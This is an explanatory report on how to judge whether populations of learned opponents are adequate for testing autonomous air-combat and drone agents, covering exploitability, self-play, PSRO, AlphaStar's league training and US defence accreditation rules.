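# Diversity and exploitability of learned opponent populations as a measure of test adequacy

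## Why a system can beat every opponent in a test and still be easy to beat

Testing an autonomous fighter aircraft or drone requires an enemy to test it against. Live trials are slow and expensive, so engineers do much of this work in simulation, where software plays the enemy. They used to write that software by hand, but increasingly it is a machine-learning agent that developed its own tactics over a very large number of simulated engagements. A set of such agents, kept for training or testing, is an opponent population. Two candidate measures of whether a population is good enough for a test are diversity, meaning how much the opponents differ from one another, and exploitability, meaning roughly how heavily a well-chosen opponent can beat a given player.

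The diversity and exploitability of an opponent population matter because beating many opponents does not guarantee beating all of them. The system under test is the trained agent whose performance the testers want to establish, and they hold it fixed during testing. It can beat every member of the population and still lose most of its engagements with an opponent that nobody thought to train.

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained air-combat agents partly against learned opponents. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. These agents flew simulated F-16s and A-4s, first against a simple aircraft that wandered between random points, then against one that hunted them and fired. They next fought copies of themselves, and finally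 a random mix of the agents from the previous stage. A separate "commander" agent then learned to tell each aircraft when to attack, engage or defend in three-against-three battles. Its opponents attacked 40% of the time, engaged 40% and defended 20%. The team also ran the trained agents in VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator. The commander's opponents came from the same training process as the aircraft it commands, and its training record covers only battles against that one mixture.

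Scripted opponents have the same problem, but worse. According to *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, policies trained against static or scripted opponents often overfit to a narrow set of enemy behaviours and cope poorly with unfamiliar ones. Testers also cannot run every possible scenario. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) mentions simulations that cover trillions of scenarios, but still describes the possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world as too numerous to test comprehensively. Every test therefore covers only a sample of these interactions, and the choice of opponents strongly affects which ones are included.

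### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

A policy is a rule that maps what a player observes to what it does, possibly at random. "Always throw rock" is a policy, and so is "throw each shape a third of the time". The payoff is the score a player gets at the end, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie in rock-paper-scissors. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A simulated dogfight with a winner and a loser fits that description fairly well, but a real mission fits less well because both sides might prefer to withdraw.

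A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed policy. Against a player that throws rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, the best response is to throw rock every time, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average of 0.4 points a round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to throw each shape a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play also guarantees each side at least a certain average score whatever the other does. That score is the side's value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0 for both sides.

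Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper, so no single scale of strength can rank the three. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the game as its standard example of non-transitivity. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) observes that in non-transitive games developers want their agents to become stronger, "but against whom is unclear".

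Against an opponent that throws paper with probability p and rock with probability r, the scissors-heavy player wins 0.4 × (p − r) points a round on average, so it beats every opponent that throws paper more often than rock. A tester could assemble a thousand such opponents, all different, and the scissors-heavy player would beat every one of them over a long enough match. It would still lose an average of 0.4 points a round to an opponent that always throws rock.

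Something similar happens in more complex games. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several training recipes for a card-playing agent. The same recipe ranked first against each of four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based bot and two large language models), but it finished near the bottom in a playoff among 20 of the trained agents. The suggested explanation is that agents trained mostly against earlier versions of themselves become good at beating players that think like them, which are the players they meet in the playoff. A tester who saw only one of the two rankings would have no reason to doubt it.

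### The worst case, the found case and the gap

The expected score of opponent o against system s is u(o, s). The score can be in points or, as in most combat examples, the share of engagements that the opponent wins. The opponent population in the test is P.

- Worst case: W(s) = the maximum of u(o, s) over all permitted opponents o
- Found case: F(s, P) = the maximum of u(o, s) over the opponents o in P
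- Adequacy gap = W(s) − F(s, P)
- Exploitability of s = W(s) − v, where v is the opponent's value of the game

Someone has to decide what "permitted" in the first line covers: which aircraft the enemy flies, what its sensors show and whether it may know the system's policy in advance. Allowing the enemy more can raise W but cannot lower it. The gap cannot be negative as long as every opponent in P is permitted. The formula for exploitability comes from *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), which defines it for two-player zero-sum games as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

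Suppose a system faces a population of 20 opponents and the most successful of them wins 4% of engagements, so F is 4%. Someone then trains a fresh opponent (one trained against the frozen system after the population was complete), and it wins 70%. If there were enough engagements for sampling error to be small, W is at least 70% and the adequacy gap is at least 66 percentage points. Both could be higher, because some other opponent might win more often.

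Exploitability also depends on v, the enemy's win rate when both sides play perfectly. If the scenario is symmetric, v is 50% and the system's exploitability is at least 20 points. If the enemy starts with an advantage that raises v to 65%, exploitability is at least 5 points. The gap is at least 66 points in both cases, so testers can use it without knowing v, which nobody knows for most military scenarios.

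Adding the fresh opponent to the population raises F to 70% and closes the known part of the gap, but the system is as easy to beat as before. The gap measures how much of the system's exploitability the test misses, so a bad system can have no gap if it fails the test.

W usually can't be computed exactly, because an exact best response requires tracing every course the game could take. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes this as barely feasible for a limited form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit form has around 10¹⁶⁰, and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Air combat with continuous controls and a hundred time steps a second is presumably harder. The practical substitute is to freeze the system and train an opponent against it. The frozen system is then part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning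 applies. Timbers and colleagues used this method to exploit their own strong version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program.

An opponent found this way is only one of the permitted opponents, so its score is a lower bound on W. If it wins 70%, the worst case is at least 70%. A 5% win rate shows only that the worst case is at least 5%, which by itself is little evidence that the system is hard to beat.

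*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) gives a small real example with Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding and bluffing game about hidden digits. In the smallest two-player version, Solly won 60% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 55% against OpenAI's o3. It won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players, and 44% of 1,000 hands against an agent trained specifically to beat it. If the test population had included only the two language models, F would have been 45%, W at least 56% and the gap at least 11 points, well outside the sampling error. Including the humans shrinks the known gap to about 4 points, which is less than the error on 100 hands. Testing against well-chosen opponents had therefore already revealed most of the weakness that the trained opponent exposed. Dewey and colleagues still call the trained opponent's score a lower bound,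 although an opponent with a larger network did no better.

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) studied a larger sample of 43 programs, written mostly for two competitions around 2000. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, and the programs try to predict each other's moves. For each program, they recorded the best score that any of the 43 achieved against it, which averaged 316 points. They then trained new opponents against each program separately, in eight configurations, and kept the best result, which averaged 420. The average adequacy gap was therefore at least 104 points out of a possible 1,000.

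For most programs, the exploitability measured with the population was between half and all of that measured with the trained opponents. Lanctot and colleagues considered this ratio steady enough to rely mainly on the population figure, which takes far less computation. That seems reasonable for ranking 43 programs but is riskier for a decision about one system, because the true worst case could be twice as bad as the measured one, or worse.

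In their data, purely random play had a measured worst-case loss of 9 points, even though it cannot lose on average. The highest of many noisy averages is partly due to luck, so the remedy is to replay the highest-scoring opponent in new games before trusting its score.

### Exploitable system, exploitable opponents, varied opponents

Discussions of opponent populations tend to conflate how exploitable the system is, how exploitable the opponents are, and how much the opponents differ from one another. The example of the scissors-heavy player (20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors) is simple enough to calculate each separately. In the worst case, this player loses an average of 0.4 points a round, regardless of which opponents are in the test. The table shows how it scores against four different populations.

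| Test population | Exploitability of each opponent | Variety | Found case F | Adequacy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of the player that throws each shape a third of the time | 0 | none | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20 copies of "always rock" | 1 | none | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" | 1 | high | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20 players that never throw rock and throw paper 50% to 100% of the time | 0.5 to 1 | some | −0.2 | 0.6 |

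In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that nobody can exploit is useless as a test, because it breaks even on average against every policy, including one that always throws scissors. This is an extreme case of a general tendency. In many games an equilibrium player does profit from some of its opponent's mistakes, but Li and Huang point out that an agent that sticks to equilibrium secures the game value and gives up the extra it could win from a flawed opponent. A tester therefore wants opponents that try to exploit a system's flaws.

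"Always rock" is a very crude opponent, but here it exposes the whole weakness. Twenty copies of it would expose nothing in a player that throws 60% rock and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. The trio of pure throwers exposes the full weakness in both cases. Some pure throw is always a best response in a single round of this game, so the trio has no gap against any policy. The last population is also varied, but only among strategies that the system beats.

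The phrase "the exploitability of a population" is also ambiguous. It can mean the exploitability of each member, or of the whole population treated as one player that picks a member at random before every game. Each member of the trio is fully exploitable, but a player that picks among the three with equal probability cannot be exploited. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) compares methods for training populations. It reports exploitability for each population as a whole and treats behavioural diversity as a separate result.

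A system can be highly exploitable without being weak in general. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so they are equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

### Accreditation, and when testing may stop

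The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets out a formal procedure for deciding whether to trust a simulation. Verification determines whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. The intended use is a detailed statement of the problem the user wants to solve, how the user will apply the simulation and what kind of output it will produce. Accrediting a set of simulated enemy pilots for training aircrews therefore does not accredit them for deciding whether to field an aircraft. For simulations that support operational tests, *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) gives the accreditation decision to the agency that runs the test, and requires a plan with acceptability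 criteria at the start of the process.

Validation in this sense measures how closely a model resembles the world, not the size of the adequacy gap. A test with twenty faithful models of enemy pilots can still leave a large gap, and adding an opponent that no air force would imitate can close it.

The idea of an adequate test comes from software engineering. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a test adequacy criterion primarily as a stopping rule, which takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns true if testing may stop. A criterion can also be a measurement between 0 and 1, which becomes a stopping rule when a threshold is set. The simplest example is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. In the 1970s researchers hoped for a criterion that would guarantee that a program which passed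 had no errors, but it soon became clear that no computable rule meets the conditions they had set. Later criteria are practical approximations, and Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between meeting one and having correct software "remains unclear".

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the stopping rule to driving simulators in which other road users react to the car under test. Testing may stop when, over a recent window of runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, hardly any new kinds of genuine failure appear and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small. The rule also requires that few of the recorded failures are simulator artefacts and that every required condition has been tested. This is sensible, but each family of scenarios has its own policy for the surrounding traffic. If that policy never tries the manoeuvre that would defeat the car, new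 failures stop appearing even though the weakness remains. Testers have no finite list of opponents to check off, as they do with the statements in a program.

Official guidance has not settled what should replace the list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for testers to define adequacy criteria and gives diversity of the test data as one example, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning. The 2025 guidebook, which matches testing problems with methods, lists adversarial testing as a remedy for exploitable vulnerabilities but not for problems of test adequacy and coverage.

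There are three views of what makes a set of opponents good enough. The first is that the opponents must represent the validated threat, meaning the enemy as the responsible authorities have described it, so an exploit that no such enemy would use does not count against the test. The second is that the opponents must cover the space of possible strategies, so that the test exposes any weakness, whoever the enemy turns out to be. The third is that the test was good enough if a new opponent, set against the finished system, finds no weakness that the population missed, regardless of which opponents the population contained.

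## How populations of learned opponents are trained

The easiest source of test opponents is usually the agents left over from training the system. The main training methods differ mostly in how they choose the learning agent's next opponent, and that choice determines what sort of opponents remain at the end.

### Self-play, cycling and forgetting

In self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself, adjusts its policy to win more often, and then plays against a copy of the adjusted policy. If the two sides have different roles, such as pursuer and evader, each has its own policy, and the two policies take turns learning while the other is frozen. Nobody has to write an opponent by hand, and the opponent improves as fast as the agent.

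An agent can keep beating its latest version without improving overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about the company's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after three steps the agent is back where it started. A tester who kept only the final agent from such a run would have an opponent that favours a single throw. A related problem is forgetting, where an agent loses the ability to beat an opponent it used to beat.

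Fictitious play addresses both problems by training each new policy against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. In a two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, but convergence can be slow. If the first policy is rock, the second is paper, and the third is paper again because paper still earns half a point a round against an even mix of rock and paper. In a large game, the agent also spends much of its time beating old versions from which it no longer learns anything.

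Prioritized fictitious self-play picks difficult past opponents more often. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) gives each past opponent a weight of (1 − x)², where x is the learner's score against it on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three opponents, it meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games. An opponent the learner has mastered almost disappears from training, but it comes back if the learner starts to forget how to beat it.

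Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared these methods in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They rated each agent on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. They measured forgetting by averaging, over the training run, the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
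|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but on average it won fewer than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself, a weakness that would not have been visible from a rating alone.

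### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Double oracle is a more systematic method from game theory. An "oracle" here is just a procedure that returns a best response. The method starts with a small population and repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the population against every other, and record the average scores in a payoff matrix.
2. Solve the matrix as if it were the whole game, which gives a mixture of the existing policies.
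3. Find a best response to that mixture, searching among all possible policies.
4. Add the best response to the population.

The procedure stops when the best response gains nothing. The table shows two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, starting from "always rock", and the final check. Both players share one population because the game is symmetric.

| Stage | Population | Payoff matrix (row player's score) | Solution | Best response |
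|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | rock | 0 | always rock | paper |
| Round 2 | rock, paper | rock: 0, −1; paper: 1, 0 | always paper | scissors |
| Check | rock, paper, scissors | rock: 0, −1, 1; paper: 1, 0, −1; scissors: −1, 1, 0 | a third each | no gain |

So far the additions are the same as in self-play. But self-play would now return to rock and repeat the cycle, whereas double oracle has kept all three throws and computes an equilibrium that plays each equally often.

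*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replace the exact best response, infeasible to compute in large games, with an approximate one found by reinforcement learning. Each member of the population is a complete policy, typically a neural network, and the payoff matrix holds average scores from simulated games.

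They also showed that the older methods are the same loop with different rules for choosing the mixture in step 2. Self-play puts all the weight on the policy that is currently learning, fictitious play puts equal weight on every earlier policy, and double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the matrix.

Lanctot and colleagues note that a best response to equilibrium opponents may not generalize to parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. This matters for testing because a flawed system could enter one of those parts by mistake, and an opponent trained under the equilibrium rule may have no good response. To address this, Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy in the population a minimum chance of appearing.

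### League training in AlphaStar

AlphaStar remains the best-known example of a large population of learned opponents, although it is now seven years old. StarCraft II players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map, and many of its strategies beat one another in circles. Vinyals and colleagues first trained agents to imitate recorded human games. They then put 12 of them into a "league" with three roles:

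- **Main agents** (three, one for each of the game's factions) learn to beat everyone. They play themselves and all the frozen past players in the league, meeting the difficult ones more often.
- **Main exploiters** (three) play only against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** (six) play against all the past players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

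Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters all periodically add frozen copies of themselves to the league. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* gives the rules for adding copies and restarting. A main exploiter adds a copy once its win rate is high enough or it has trained for a set number of steps, then restarts from a model trained to imitate human play. A league exploiter adds a copy when its win rate is high but only sometimes restarts, and main agents never restart. Restarting encourages an exploiter to find a different weakness next time. An exploiter does not need to be good in general, and Vinyals and colleagues say exploiters may quickly find specialist strategies that other players could beat. After 44 days, the league held almost 900 players.

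Exploiters helped in training, at least in smaller experiments on one map with one pairing of factions. A league of main agents alone produced a main agent rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the usual Elo formula, the total gain of 284 points means the last agent would beat the first in about 84% of games. The team also measured how hard each league as a whole was to exploit, and this score rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

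The human games seem to have mattered even more. An agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149, lower than the game's "very easy" bot at 418. Few military scenarios have a comparable archive of enemy play, so a league of simulated pilots might explore much less than AlphaStar's did.

The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a follow-up project, instead concludes that the exploiters could rarely catch up, so the computing would have been better used elsewhere. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an exploiter that restarts from human-like play has less and less chance against an agent that has trained for weeks, whether or not that agent has a weakness. In the follow-up's own league, one main agent faced eight exploiters that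 trained continually and stayed competitive throughout.

The final AlphaStar agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the official game server. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say these matches do not directly measure how exploitable the agents are under repeated play. Later work has largely tried to reduce the computation leagues need, since the extra roles add a great deal of it. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), for example, proposes exploiters that need less data.

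### Opponents that grew up with the system

Agents that train together can specialize in playing each other. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) measured this with a simple game of laser tag on a grid, where each agent sees only its surroundings. An agent that hits the other twice with a beam earns a point and sends the other back to a starting position. The team trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices), then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another.

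Agents trained together can score worse when paired with agents from other training runs, an effect Lanctot and colleagues call joint-policy correlation. They measure it as the proportional loss (D − O)/D, where D is the average combined score of pairs from the same run and O is the average for pairs from different runs. On the smallest map, the average fell from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72%. The scores fell this much even though the agents in each comparison had the same learning algorithm, map and amount of training.

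There was almost no loss in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume this is because those games require no coordination. A version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies in parallel also cut the laser-tag losses to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. Its agents scored slightly less than the ordinary agents did with partners from their own run, but far more with partners from other runs.

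The lower combined score between agents from different training runs shows that a score between two agents trained together can be a poor predictor of how either would do against anyone else. It does not show that unfamiliar opponents are harder to beat. A tag earns a point without taking one from the victim, so a lower combined score means only that agents from different runs tagged each other less. In a zero-sum dogfight, the combined score never changes, so a tester would have to compare the system's own score against opponents from its own run with its score against opponents from other runs. Rerunning the training with a new seed and testing the system against the resulting opponents is an easy way to check.

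### Newer variants

Several papers from 2026 try to improve PSRO. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the method chooses which policy to add. It bases the choice on population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of policies in the population. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution after one round of PSRO was "always paper", which loses a full point per game to scissors. A player who mixed the same two throws, playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, would lose at most a third of a point per game on average. The population exploitability is therefore 1/3, and it falls to 0 once scissors is added.

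The method trains several candidate opponents, estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the best response it trained while making that estimate. In the paper's experiments, the method reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO with fewer additions to the population.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a worst-case result about rules that choose PSRO's mixture from the payoff matrix of the existing population alone. For any such rule and any number of strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. Real games may be easier. Still, testers cannot find out what their population is missing by running a complete round-robin among the opponents they already have.

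The other obstacle is the number of games PSRO needs, since it normally trains a separate best response for each player in every round. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games and train all the players' responses from it. Their recorded games may not cover the situations a true best response would create, so they add some deliberate exploration while recording, or return to ordinary training every few rounds. A tester looking for exploits has reason to be wary of recorded games, because an unexpected exploit is likely to involve moves that no player made during recording.

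In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replace reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each new opponent as a commented program. The model receives the rules and either the current opponents' code or a description of them, and in most versions it revises its program based on its score. They tried this on a small poker game and on repeated rock-paper-scissors, where they tested the resulting mixtures against the 43 hand-written programs described earlier. The least exploitable version lost an average of 25 points a match to whichever program did best against it, compared with 423 points for PSRO with neural networks.

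The 25 points are only one case that was found. The opponent's readable code may be more useful for accreditation, because if such an opponent beats the system, an analyst can read the code to see what tactic it used, which is much harder with a neural network. Nobody appears to have shown that this works for something as complex as air combat.

### Military and drone systems

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, run by the US military research agency DARPA, pitted eight teams' programs against one another in simulated F-16 gunfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, an agent made up of three flying policies and a selector that switched between them ten times a second. The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than it lost, the team added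 the agent's past versions, its individual flying policies and imitations of rival teams' agents. There were thirty opponents in all, plus self-play. The sampling favoured difficult opponents, but each one appeared in at least 0.2% and at most 11.7% of matches.

To choose which version to enter, the team tested candidates in 100 engagements against each of three opponents: an early version of the agent and two single flying policies. The team chose these opponents because they resembled earlier versions of competitors' agents. The top candidate won 191 engagements and lost 57, but both single policies were also components of that candidate, so the test included no opponent built independently of the agent. At the final event, the agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 and lost the championship match to Heron Systems. The test had not included Heron's agent, but the loss doesn't prove that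 the test was bad, since Heron's agent may simply have been better.

Selmonaj and colleagues trained the air-combat agents described earlier in four levels, and called the last one "league-play". Their league was more limited than AlphaStar's because it had no exploiters. The level-four F-16 attack policy won 64% of one-on-one fights against its level-three version and lost 15%, but it had trained against that version. The full system won 83% of ten-against-ten battles, but the enemy aircraft again used policies from the study, with the mixture shifted towards attacking.

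Gavin and Bronz trained three simulated drones carrying nets to catch a fourth. Each side kept a growing pool of frozen opponents and played half its games against the latest one and half against the pool. The run took about five and a half hours on one desktop computer. They also trained some pursuers only against a scripted evader and others by plain self-play. The table shows how often each team caught two of the evaders.

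| How the pursuers trained | Caught the scripted evader | Caught the evader trained with the pool method |
|---|---|---|
| Against the scripted evader only | 65% | 4% |
| Self-play against the latest evader | 69% | 23% |
| Half latest evader, half pool | 88% | 88% |

A developer who tested the first team only on the evader it trained against would have missed nearly all of its weakness. The 88% in the bottom right calls for some caution, because those pursuers and that evader trained together. But the same pursuers also caught between 77% and 93% of the learned evaders from the other training methods, so their success was not limited to the evader they trained with. None of these evaders trained against the finished pursuers, and all the results come from simulations in an arena without obstacles.

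Less public information is available about systems that have flown. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot on board who can switch back to human control. The aircraft will test several AI agents in the next phase of a programme aimed at combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes close-range mock dogfights as already routine for AI. DARPA's announcement does not disclose which opponents the agents trained against or faced in testing, or whether the two sets overlapped. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

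### Training a system and testing it call for different opponents

A training population exists to improve the agent for a given amount of computing. An opponent that always wins may be of little use for this, and Gavin and Bronz count games against opponents that are too strong or too weak as wasted time. In a test, however, an opponent that always wins is the most valuable one, because it alone determines the found case. Population exploitability, the standard measure of a good training population, can also mislead a tester. In rock-paper-scissors, the player that throws each shape a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, the best possible score, but is useless as a test opponent.

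Opponents also become less useful for testing once the system has trained against them. AlphaStar's main exploiters attacked the current versions of the main agents, which then practised against those exploiters. If such training works, the finished system beats every opponent in its own league, so the found case is almost guaranteed to be low and is weak evidence about the worst case. Vinyals and colleagues partly avoided this by also testing against separate agents held out of training, but those agents followed particular human strategies and were not trained to beat the final system. Developers who want to test with some of their learned opponents have to set them aside before training ends, and the system then loses the chance to practise against them.

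## The view that opponents should represent the validated threat

An air force deciding whether to field an autonomous fighter wants to know how the aircraft would perform against the enemy it expects to meet. The view closest to current US defence rules is that a simulated opponent belongs in the test if it matches that enemy's equipment, tactics and doctrine (the way a force teaches its people to fight). It is hard to forecast losses in a war from losses to an opponent that resembles no known force.

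### The case for realistic opponents

The system described earlier loses 4% of engagements to the most successful member of its test population and 70% to a fresh opponent. If the real enemy fought like the fresh opponent 1% of the time and like the population member the rest of the time, the system would lose about 4.7% of engagements. A commander who saw only the 70% figure might reject a good aircraft.

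Making a system harder to exploit can also make it perform worse against the likely enemy. Suppose intelligence officers know that an enemy in rock-paper-scissors throws paper half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each. The scissors-heavy player from the earlier examples wins an average of 0.1 points a round against this enemy, while the unexploitable player, who throws each shape a third of the time, only breaks even. A test that ranked the two by exploitability alone would favor the unexploitable player, even though it does worse against the expected enemy.

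The threat-based view also determines which opponents are "permitted" in the worst case. If the responsible authority has validated ten opponents and permits no others, a test that includes all ten has an adequacy gap of zero. Although this closes the gap by definition, every worst case depends on someone's decision about what the enemy may do, and intelligence analysts are probably better placed to make that decision than the engineers who trained the system.

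Distrust of unrealistic opponents seems to follow from the rules, though it is not written in them. Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, testers can accredit a simulation only for conditions in which someone has checked it. A learned opponent uses whatever tactics score well, including ones that take the simulation into unchecked conditions. If it wins with a turn at a speed where the aerodynamic model is wrong, testers have no basis for using the result. It might also win with turns that would make a human pilot black out, but such a win matters only if the enemy might fly uncrewed aircraft.

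### How a model of the enemy gets approved

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 makes the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, rather than the developer, the final validation authority for non-US forces and capabilities in the department's simulations. The military services have the same role for shared models of their own forces.

Manual 5000.102 adds further requirements when simulation results stand in for live data in an operational test, which checks whether a system works for typical users in realistic combat conditions. It explicitly covers threat models. The process runs roughly as follows:

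1. The agency that will run the test writes an accreditation plan, which includes how much uncertainty in the results it will accept.
2. The manager responsible for the model lists the outputs to compare with live data, the conditions to vary, and any important conditions that the comparison leaves out.
3. Testers collect live data across as much of the relevant range as they can and compare it with the model's output. They may not validate a model with the data that its developers used to create, fit or train it.
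4. The manager reports the model's uncertainty, including constant errors that more runs would not reduce.
5. The agency decides whether to accredit the model for the stated use, normally before the simulation runs that count towards the official result.

This process suits a simulated missile better than a simulated pilot. Testers can compare the missile's range and turn rate with measurements, but to check a learned opponent the same way, they would need records of what enemy pilots do in many situations. If developers trained the opponent to imitate such records, they would need other records to validate it. If the opponent learned by self-play, all the records would be available for validation, but there would be little reason to expect its behavior to match them. Further training would presumably create a new version of the opponent, and Instruction 5000.61 requires the paperwork to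 identify which version the validators examined.

When live data are missing, Manual 5000.102 allows substitutes such as expert review or comparison with a more detailed model, but the lack of data may still rule out accreditation. Live trials in which pilots play the enemy could supply some of the missing data, although testers would then be comparing the model with an imitation. Suitable aircraft are also in short supply. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, calls for enough aircraft with modern radars and jammers to represent enemy fighters.

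The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, describes a similar split between equipment and behaviour. Analysts can often define an enemy weapon's physical limits much faster than they can determine how its sensors operate or how it makes decisions, and a detailed threat model can take years. The board therefore suggests basing a programme's requirements on physics and setting only broad requirements for the aspects of the threat that change quickly. Testers could in principle do the same with opponents, specifying their equipment from intelligence and leaving their tactics open.

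Validated models are also scarce. According to DOT&E, rival powers are developing weapons faster than the US is developing validated, detailed models. For operational tests, recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. Even if both are accurate, there are many tactics that neither includes.

### What the manual on testing AI requires

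The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 has governed operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since December 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as images marked "tank" or "truck". It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", though the department plans to update it once test procedures for them mature. Testers of an air-combat agent trained by reinforcement learning must therefore follow the general rules on simulations and threat models, but need not follow the manual's AI rules. Those rules are still the closest thing to an official description of an adequate AI test.

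The manual gives two examples of adequacy criteria. One is the diversity of the test dataset, meaning how similar it is to the training dataset. The other is how closely the combinations of features in a dataset match those in the operational environment.

Diversity in this sense means difference from the opponents the system trained against, not variety within the test population. Twenty copies of one opponent would count as diverse if the system had never trained against anything like it. Matching the operational environment is close to the threat-based view, but it can conflict with diversity. If developers trained the system against good models of the enemy, a more realistic test opponent will usually be more like the training opponents, and therefore less diverse.

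The manual also distinguishes four datasets. The analogy to opponents in the right-hand column of the table is not part of the manual.

| Dataset | Rule | Nearest equivalent among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train on it, and testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance | Opponents the system trained against |
| Validation | Comes from the same source as the training data and serves to tune the model | Opponents that helped developers choose a version |
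| Test | Developers and testers share it | A common benchmark set |
| Independent test | Shares no item with the other three, and testers withhold it from developers | Opponents that only the testers hold |

By this standard, the three opponents that Lockheed Martin's team used to choose its AlphaDogfight entry were validation data. According to the manual, the independent set must be representative of real operations and use existing scenarios, such as those from defence planning. It must also contain some examples unlike the training data, and it is expected to grow over time.

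The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), recommends involving test teams early in development. It gives broader reasons for this, but early involvement would also help testers reserve opponents for testing.

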